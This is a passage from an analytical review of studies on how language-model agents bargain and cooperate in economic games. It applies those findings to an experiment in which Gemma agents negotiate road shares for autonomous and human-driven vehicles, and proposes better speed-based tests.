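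Stated patience affects how language models bargain. Deng and colleagues told some agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, and the price moved against them. Liang and Xu gave patience as a number. Their experimental conditions together explained only 15% of the variation in profit shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Negotiations took longer when they removed discounting from the prompt. The road agents might also respond if Zhou and colleagues varied the discount factor.

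### What a stronger model gains

Stronger models agree only slightly more often, because most models already agree almost every time. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the agreement rate rose from 96.8% for the weakest group of models to 99.9% for the middle group and 100% for the strongest. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 agreed more often than the newer Claude Opus 4.5 (96.5% versus 94.1%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

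Agents that hold out for more can lose some deals. In the study of bilateral trade, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the gains as a seller but had its lowest agreement rate in that role. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster and settled sooner as a buyer, but took only 24.3% of the gains. OpenAI's o3 opened with high demands and then conceded enough to reach deals, which gave it a large share and a high agreement rate. The aggressive road agents also opened with high demands, but rarely conceded enough to reach a deal.

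The models differed more in the quality of their deals. Liang and Xu told their agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money. One side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between the middle group and none between the strongest. Two models that did not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these errors, at rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in the weakest group that does reason. The two non-reasoning models were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

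Gemma 3 12B is close to Qwen2.5-14B in size. Although the Gemma agent in the printed deadlock refused a good offer and the Qwen agent accepted a bad one, both errors come from failing to compare an offer with the alternative. A stronger model might well have accepted the offer Gemma refused.

A strong model tends to take more of the profit when it bargains with a weaker one from the same developer. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in every combination. Each cell gives the buyer's share of the profit, then the seller's.

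| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9%, 62.1% | 52.3%, 47.7% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2%, 64.8% | 41.9%, 58.1% |

Researchers can treat such a table as a game, called a meta-game, in which each player chooses a model to bargain for it. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study language models dividing items that each side valued differently. In the table above, the buyer and seller each do better with GPT-5.2 whichever model the other chooses, so in equilibrium both use it. The buyer then gets 37.9%, less than the 41.9% it would get if both used the smaller model.

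A stronger model has less of an advantage when the models come from different developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the strongest models in the experiment, but it kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller against the other two. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistent relation between a model's size and its bargaining performance, and Shah and colleagues reported that better models did not bargain better. These findings are compatible with Liang and Xu's, because a model can stop making arithmetic mistakes without getting better at judging when to concede.

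In E-Commerce Bench, accepting a supplier's first price would score 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596, and no model bargained a supplier down to its lowest acceptable price. If different models bargained for AVs and HVs, the division of the road could depend on the models as well as on the traffic. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using Gemma for both.

### Ignoring the alternative

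In the printed deadlock, the HVs' agent refused 0.35 of the road when its fallback was 0.222. Liang and Xu set the value of failing to agree at zero for both sides, so their results cannot show whether stronger models would avoid this mistake. PieArena gives its agents an outside option and scores them on it. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 all scored a perfect 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.968 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.961. By this measure, the failure is uncommon in recent models.

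The ultimatum game isolates the same decision. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones as unfair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models did the same unless they were instructed to act purely as rational maximisers. The aggressive road agents were instructed to get as much road as possible, but also to be assertive and keep a consistent character, so their instructions did not clearly rule out rejecting an offer as unfair.

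*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested whether models consider the payoff from rejecting an offer. In one version of the game, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. A responder that compares payoffs should reject an offer of 35, while one that follows a remembered threshold of 30 would accept it. Models differed in how they responded to the change. In the ordinary game, where accepting always earns more points, Gemma 2 rejected essentially every offer.

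Zhou and colleagues used Gemma 3, the successor to Gemma 2. Gemma 2's behaviour suggests that Gemma models in general could tend to refuse, though Gemma 3 may differ and the road game has different rules. In the same study, average ultimatum offers ranged across models from 20% to 60% of the sum, so generalising from any one model is risky.

### Whether stronger models cooperate less

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, recent models mostly defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this game and three other social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. All six models always defected in this game, whether or not they reasoned first. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their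 Own?* (2026) found the same for eight of nine models, all except the older GPT-4o.

Repeating the game produces much more variation. Affonso's models played ten rounds and saw what had happened in earlier ones. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The trend across generations depended on the developer:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
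|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

The larger and more recent GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so even OpenAI's models did not simply become less cooperative as they improved.

Some of this cooperation is consistent with self-interest. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A one-shot game also has no later round in which to retaliate, so this pattern fits the defection that Tewolde and colleagues observed. Claude Opus 4.6, however, cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round. Different instructions may also partly explain the disagreement, because Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents selfish goals, while Affonso described the game neutrally.

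Other results are harder to reconcile. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in virtually every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning, even when they could see no past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues also tested models without reasoning, but those models defected.

Non-reasoning models may cooperate without understanding the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested such models on a harmony game, in which each player scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both selfish and generous players should therefore always cooperate, but the models did so only about 60% of the time.

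A model's behaviour in a social dilemma is also a poor guide to how it would bargain for road space. Affonso found no relation between how often models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and how much they claimed in the demand game. The games differ because a large claim in the demand game succeeds only if the other player makes a small one, whereas defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

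In CoopEval, changing the rules restored much of the cooperation, and contracts and mediators worked best. Players can sign a contract that attaches payments to their actions. Suppose the contract makes a lone defector pay 2 to the cooperator. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A mediator acts for players who choose to hand it their decisions, following a plan they know in advance. On a road, a mediator could keep each population to its own part if both signed up, and leave the traffic mixed otherwise.

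Repeating the game helped much less when the models kept meeting different partners, as drivers on a highway do. Contracts and mediators don't depend on meeting the same partner again, but somebody has to enforce them, and the original road-sharing model doesn't assume an enforcer.

Similarity can also induce cooperation without enforcement. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the models that defected by default switched to full cooperation when their reported similarity to their opponent reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. The two road agents were copies of the same model, so telling them this would be a simple way to test whether similarity also affects bargaining.

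### Vehicles that talk to each other

Language models have also controlled individual vehicles. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed several models in a driving simulator, where each issued a command such as "slow down" every half second and could message nearby vehicles in English. An earlier version appeared in May 2025 as *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play*. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

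Each of these agents aimed to maximise the combined reward of all the cooperating vehicles rather than only its own. In some scenarios, a stationary truck that earned no reward of its own was supposed to warn other vehicles about traffic they could not see. A self-interested truck would have no reason to send the warning, and a self-interested car might exaggerate its hurry to get others to give way. The experiments therefore test whether language models can coordinate through language when they have a common goal.

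Without practice, the agents mostly could not coordinate by talking. Either their messages were unhelpful, or they did not act on sensible ones. Cui and colleagues then compared three ways of learning from up to 60 practice runs. An agent could reflect on its own mistakes, store corrected actions, or discuss a failed run with the other agents and agree on a strategy. The table shows how often vehicles reached their destination in time without a collision in the three scenarios where their plans conflicted. Where there are two numbers, the first is for silent agents and the second for agents that could talk.

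| Learning method | Overtaking | Merging | Leaving the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2%, 11.7% | 0%, 32.8% | 66.1%, 46.7% |
| Own reflection | 36.7%, 43.3% | 84.4%, 80.0% | 67.2%, 45.6% |
| Stored corrections | 33.3%, 61.1% | 64.4%, 60.0% | 51.1%, 43.3% |
| Group discussion (talking only) | 95.6% | 93.3% | 81.1% |

Cui and colleagues write that agents generally did better without messages when merging and leaving the highway. Their results clearly support this only for leaving the highway. When merging, untrained agents did far better with messages, and trained agents did only about four percentage points worse with them. The results also varied widely among the three training runs for each figure. For example, when vehicles with stored corrections exchanged messages, their success rate in leaving the highway had a standard deviation of almost 40 percentage points.

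Group discussion worked best in all three scenarios. It gave the agents explicit rules about who should say what and how to respond, and they came to rely on short signals such as "hold" and "go" instead of elaborate messages. The Gemma road agents had no comparable chance to learn, because Zhou and colleagues started every negotiation with a new pair. Experience might teach such agents to reach agreement, but it could equally teach them to exploit an opponent that gives way.

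GPT-4o-mini took about ten seconds to decide what to do in each half second of driving, so Cui and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a much smaller and older model, to imitate its successful runs. DistilGPT2 made each decision in less than half a second and succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts across the same three scenarios. Small models can therefore coordinate well on a familiar task after suitable training, even though GPT-4o-mini, itself a small model, failed at most of these tasks when it first tried them.

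## Whether the studies measure the same thing

The four traffic studies all address collective rationality, but they differ in who acts, what the agents want and what counts as success.

| | Model | Highway study | Simulation | Language-model study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | One player for each population | Individual car and truck drivers | AVs that share one neural network, and HVs with fixed rules | One Gemma agent for each population |
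| **What they want** | The highest speed for their population | Speed, by assumption | For AVs, their own speed minus a penalty for changing lanes | As much road as possible, or a fair division |
| **Without cooperation** | Fully mixed traffic at a calculated speed | Fully mixed traffic at a calculated speed | A run in which AVs change lanes by the same rule as HVs | A division in proportion to density, after four rounds of delay |
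| **Test** | A Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium with separated traffic | A positive surplus, with neither class slower than the mixed speed and at least one faster | Steady traffic, with neither population slower than in the baseline, within a tolerance | Claims that add up to 1 or less (agreement) and to more than 0.8 (utilisation) |
| **Result** | Such equilibria exist whenever the surplus is positive | Cooperation in 13.83% of snapshots | All 12 scenarios pass with a 4% tolerance | 69.4% of negotiations end in agreement |

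The percentages in the last row are not comparable. The highway figure is a share of moments, while the simulation figure is a share of scenarios, each of which passes or fails based on speeds from ten-minute periods. The 69.4% figure includes negotiations with fair agents, which are not purely self-interested. Pairs of aggressive agents agreed only 31% of the time.

The model, the highway study and the simulation all compare speeds with a baseline, but the language-model study reports no speeds. Zhou and colleagues write that they examine coordination and resource allocation "rather than directly establishing Nash equilibria or theoretical Pareto efficiency". Their October paper scores outcomes only by agreement rate.

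Even "road share" means different things on the highway and in the negotiations. For highway traffic, Chen and colleagues infer it from density and speed, so a class that travels faster at the same density has a larger share by definition. In the negotiations, it is a number that an agent claims, and it does not determine any speed.

### Baselines for speed

The model and the highway study calculate their baseline from the same equation, which assumes that vehicles are in random order. Traffic that is slightly better sorted than random will beat this baseline even if both populations still use the whole road. In the worked example, if 40% of the AVs followed an HV rather than 50%, all vehicles would travel at 0.37 instead of 0.3625, and that would count as cooperation in the highway test. The simulation's baseline is another run of the simulator, in which vehicles may already have partly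 sorted themselves. If that run reached 0.37, a speed of 0.37 would not count as an improvement in the simulation.

Neither speed test checks for equilibrium directly. In the highway study, Chen and colleagues prove that the surplus is positive exactly when neither class is slower than the mixed speed and at least one is faster. But they assume the traffic is already at a Pareto-efficient equilibrium and uses the whole road, so the proof does not show that traffic passing the speed test is at such an equilibrium. In the worked example, if each population took 0.49 of the road, both would travel at about 0.39 and pass the test, although either could go faster by claiming the unused 2%.

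In the simulation study, Chen and colleagues also compare maps of speed and flow with the model's predictions and treat the resemblance as further support. Much of the resemblance is to be expected, because they derived the model's speed functions from the simulator's car-following formula, set its scaling parameters to match the simulated headways and fitted its split factor to the simulated speeds. Speed also falls with density whether or not anybody cooperates. The maps of improvement over the baseline are more informative, but they match the predictions less closely and include losses that the model does not predict.

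### Road allocated and speed gained

The worked example makes it possible to convert road shares into speeds, which Zhou and colleagues do not do. Suppose the AVs' agent claims 0.40 of the road and the HVs' agent claims 0.45, with both densities at 0.3. Together the claims cover 85% of the road and pass the utilisation test. The AVs would travel at 1 − 0.3/0.40 = 0.25 and the HVs at 1 − 0.3/0.45 = 0.33. Both would be faster in fully mixed traffic, at 0.3625.

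The 80% threshold is too low for these assumptions. If both populations share one speed function and AVs need 25% more room behind HVs, the two minimum shares add up to at least 94% of the road, whatever the proportion of AVs to HVs. An agreement that covers less than that must leave at least one population slower than in mixed traffic. Even with the simulation's tolerance of 4%, an even division in the worked example would have to cover 92% of the road. A threshold of 80% would fit a road with equal numbers of AVs and HVs if AVs needed twice as much room behind an HV as behind another AV.

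In heavy traffic, an agreement can pass the test without leaving enough room for the vehicles. Zhou and colleagues say only that their densities are relative to a common reference. If that reference is jam density, as in the worked example, a population needs a share at least as large as its density just to stand still. At densities of 0.4 and 0.5, the vehicles fill 90% of the road at a standstill, but claims totaling 0.85 would pass. In 17 of the 45 traffic states, the total density is 0.9 or 1.

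Converting shares into speeds can also change which offers look good. The table converts the shares in the printed negotiation between two fair agents, at densities of 0.6 for AVs and 0.3 for HVs, using the same assumptions as the worked example. It shows what each population would have got if the AVs' agent had accepted the share left over from the HVs' claim.

| Outcome | AVs' share | AVs' speed | HVs' share | HVs' speed |
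|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in round 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Offer in round 2 | 0.625 | 0.040 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| Agreement in round 3 | 0.650 | 0.077 | 0.350 | 0.143 |
| Fallback | 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Fully mixed traffic | – | 0.050 | – | 0.050 |

Both populations would have had a larger discounted road share under the first offer. But the AVs' agent was right to refuse it if the measure is speed, because the AVs would have been at a standstill. The second offer would also have made the AVs slower than in mixed traffic. The final agreement makes both populations faster than in mixed traffic.

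In the printed deadlock, at densities of 0.7 and 0.2, the mixed speed would be 0.061. Of the five offers by the AVs' agent, only the third (0.75 for AVs and 0.25 for HVs) would have let both populations travel faster than this. By the fifth round, the agent offered to confine its vehicles to 65% of the road, less than they would occupy at a standstill. The agents had no speed figures, so these offers were not errors under their instructions. The exact results depend on the straight-line speed formula, and at such high densities a small change in share changes speed a lot.

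### Breakdowns that end in an orderly road

When the agents fail to agree, the fallback divides the whole road between the two populations in proportion to their densities. Each population's density within its share then equals the total density, ρ. If both have the same speed function u, they both travel at u(ρ).

In fully mixed traffic, by contrast, both populations travel at the speed for a density of ρ/(1 − s), where s is the cooperation surplus. When s is positive, this density is higher than ρ, so both populations travel more slowly than they would under the fallback. In the worked example, the fallback gives each population half the road and a speed of 0.40, compared with 0.3625 in mixed traffic.

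This division would be collectively rational in the game-theoretic model. It uses the whole road, gives both populations more than their minimum shares and is an equilibrium of the original bidding game. Each population's share of the surplus also equals its share of the traffic. The original 2022 model, with its single speed function, meets the condition for this result. A breakdown in the language-model experiment therefore imposes the kind of outcome that players in the game-theoretic model try to reach.

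A breakdown causes delay. If the discount factor of 0.9 per round applied to speeds, a speed of 0.40 reached after four rounds of waiting would be worth only 0.26, less than the speed of mixed traffic at the start.

The two games also reward agreement for different reasons. In the model, agreement frees road space, while in the language-model experiment it only avoids delay. By the fifth round of the experiment, the agents together have nothing left to gain from agreeing, because their fallback shares already add up to the whole road, so any deal that gives one population more gives the other less. If failing to agree led to mixed traffic instead, the agents in the worked example would still have 5.9% of the road to divide in the last round.

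The fallback looks worse if HVs need longer headways than AVs. With the simulation's headways and equal numbers of vehicles in random order, HVs need 57% of the road to go as fast as they would in mixed traffic, but the fallback gives them 50%. They would be slower than in mixed traffic at any proportion of AVs, as long as the road is busy enough for headways to determine speed. The agents are told in the traffic text that HVs need more road, but the fallback doesn't account for this.

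### Scoring the outcomes again

The comparison between the two extreme pairings depends on how breakdowns are scored. Zhou and colleagues count every breakdown as a failure of the utilisation test. In the third row of the table, a breakdown is instead scored by the road that the fallback allocates.

| Score, with traffic text | Both aggressive | Both fair |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 31.9% | 99.3% |
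| Utilisation test, breakdowns fail | 31.1% | 72.6% |
| Utilisation test, breakdowns judged by the fallback | 99.3% | 73.3% |
| Road left unallocated on average, including fallbacks | 1.3% | At least 5.3% |

*(The last two rows are calculated from the published counts and averages and are not results that Zhou and colleagues report.)*

The aggressive pair goes from far behind to far ahead because the program allocated the whole road in 92 of the pair's 135 negotiations. The third row scores the aggressive agents on a division they did not choose, so it is a poor measure of their bargaining, but it does describe the road the vehicles would end up with.

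Nearly all of the aggressive pair's agreements passed the utilisation test, but the average agreement left the denser population too slow to meet the model's speed test. With one speed function and the 25% type sensitivity, a population can receive at most about 3.5 percentage points less than its proportional share before it becomes slower than in the mix. Denser AVs received 9.1 points less on average, and denser HVs received about 8.5 points less, assuming those agreements also covered 96% of the road.

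For instance, if AVs made up 70% of the traffic, they would need 66.5% of the road but typically got about 61%. That share corresponds to a split factor of about −1.1, which is outside the model's range of 0 to 1. On these assumptions, two aggressive agents would be closer to collective rationality when their negotiations broke down than when they agreed.

The average agreement still fails with different headways, although the group that gets too little road changes. With the simulation's headways and 70% AVs, the AVs would have enough road, but the HVs would need 37% of it and get about 35%. With 30% AVs, the HVs would need 75% and get about 61%. Some individual agreements may pass even though the average does not. Zhou and colleagues recorded the densities and final claims of every negotiation, so anyone with those records could calculate the speeds for each case without running the language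 model again.

### What a comparable test would need

A test of the model's prediction would have to make language-model agents bargain over speed. Each agent's instructions could include a table of the speeds its population would reach with different shares of the road, and the speed of mixed traffic. The agent's goal would be to maximise its population's average speed, and the instructions would not mention being aggressive or fair.

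If the agents failed to agree, traffic would stay mixed. It could also stay mixed during the bargaining, with each agent scored on its average speed over all five rounds. Delay would then lower the scores only by the speed that the populations could have gained in the meantime. In the worked example, an even division reached in the third round would give an average speed of 0.385, about 4% below the 0.40 for immediate agreement. Under the present discount rule, the same delay lowers the score by 19%.

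The new rules would also shrink the advantage of speaking first. A rational follower would accept no less than its minimum share, so the leader would get 0.529 of the road and the follower 0.471, compared with 0.672 and 0.328 under the current rules.

Agents that claim round numbers would have trouble hitting such a narrow range. If they claimed shares in steps of 0.05, only an even split would work. The experimenters could widen the range by assuming stronger type sensitivity. If AVs needed twice as much room behind HVs, the surplus at equal densities would be 0.2. Neither population would then be slower than in mixed traffic, as long as the whole road was divided and each share was between 0.40 and 0.60.

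In the present road experiment, more agreement always looks like better coordination, so the test should also include traffic in which the surplus is negative. Agreement would then be a mistake for at least one population, and good bargainers would leave the traffic mixed. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language models, similarly measures whether agents recognise when no worthwhile deal exists.

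Testing whether any agent could gain by changing its strategy would show whether an outcome is an equilibrium. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) reports a check like the one suggested earlier for the ring road, in which three randomly chosen agents were retrained in separate tests. Their rewards rose by up to 20% on average in some settings, even though the population's behaviour had become stable. Agents in steady traffic might therefore also be able to gain by changing their strategies.

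Researchers could test this in language-model agents without retraining them. They could keep one agent's instructions fixed, replace the other's claim with a range of alternatives and let the negotiation continue from there. If an alternative reliably led to a higher average speed, the original claim was not a best reply. Each alternative would need many repetitions because the model's replies vary.

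An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, as fully mixed traffic is when there is a surplus. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) accounts for this by recording whether agents in games with explicit payoffs reached a Nash equilibrium and, if so, which one. This separates a failure to respond to incentives from a tendency to settle on the worse equilibrium. Applied to the road, the method would classify each outcome as an orderly division, mixed traffic in equilibrium, or neither.

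Agreement, waste, delay and division also need separate scores. Liang and Xu already report agreement, the number of rounds, and efficiency before and after discounting. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* separately measures whether an agent avoids losses, how much it gains for itself and how much the two sides gain together. A single agreement rate can hide differences in surplus. In TERMS-Bench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro made a deal in 99.9% of the cases where one was possible, more often than any other model, but its surplus score was 0.522, compared with 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6.

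Suppose two road agents in the worked example settle in the third round on 0.48 for AVs and 0.50 for HVs:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Yes |
| **Waste** | 0.02 of the road, about a third of the surplus |
| **Delay** | Two rounds of mixed traffic |
| **Division of the surplus** | 16% to AVs, 50% to HVs, 34% unused |
| **Speed after agreement** | 0.375 for AVs and 0.40 for HVs, both above 0.3625 |
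| **Equilibrium** | No, since either could claim the unused road |

This result would count only as a pass on the utilisation test. The separate scores show that both populations gained but could have gained more, and that the HVs did better.

### Replication by other researchers

Jia Li and Di Chen co-wrote all four studies, and Michael Zhang co-wrote three. It is normal for a group to develop its own idea with several methods, but the shared authorship means the results are not four independent confirmations. The simulation study cites the highway study as evidence that type sensitivity and collective rationality exist in real traffic, and it uses that study's method for estimating the split. If the highway surplus is wrong, as the published curves suggest, the later work loses part of its support.

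The studies also share assumptions that a new data set would not test. The same equation for the speed of mixed traffic determines both the highway results and the theoretical predictions for the simulation. Another research group could calculate that speed differently, or measure it on stretches of road where the two kinds of vehicle can be shown to be mixed. It could also define cooperation by the vehicles' positions, then test whether cooperating vehicles travel faster.

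Independent researchers could set their baseline, tolerance and definition of success before seeing any results. For the language-model study, they would also need to write their own prompts and use several models. Repeating the negotiations with the original prompts and Gemma would show whether the agreement rates are stable, but the experiment would still not measure speed.
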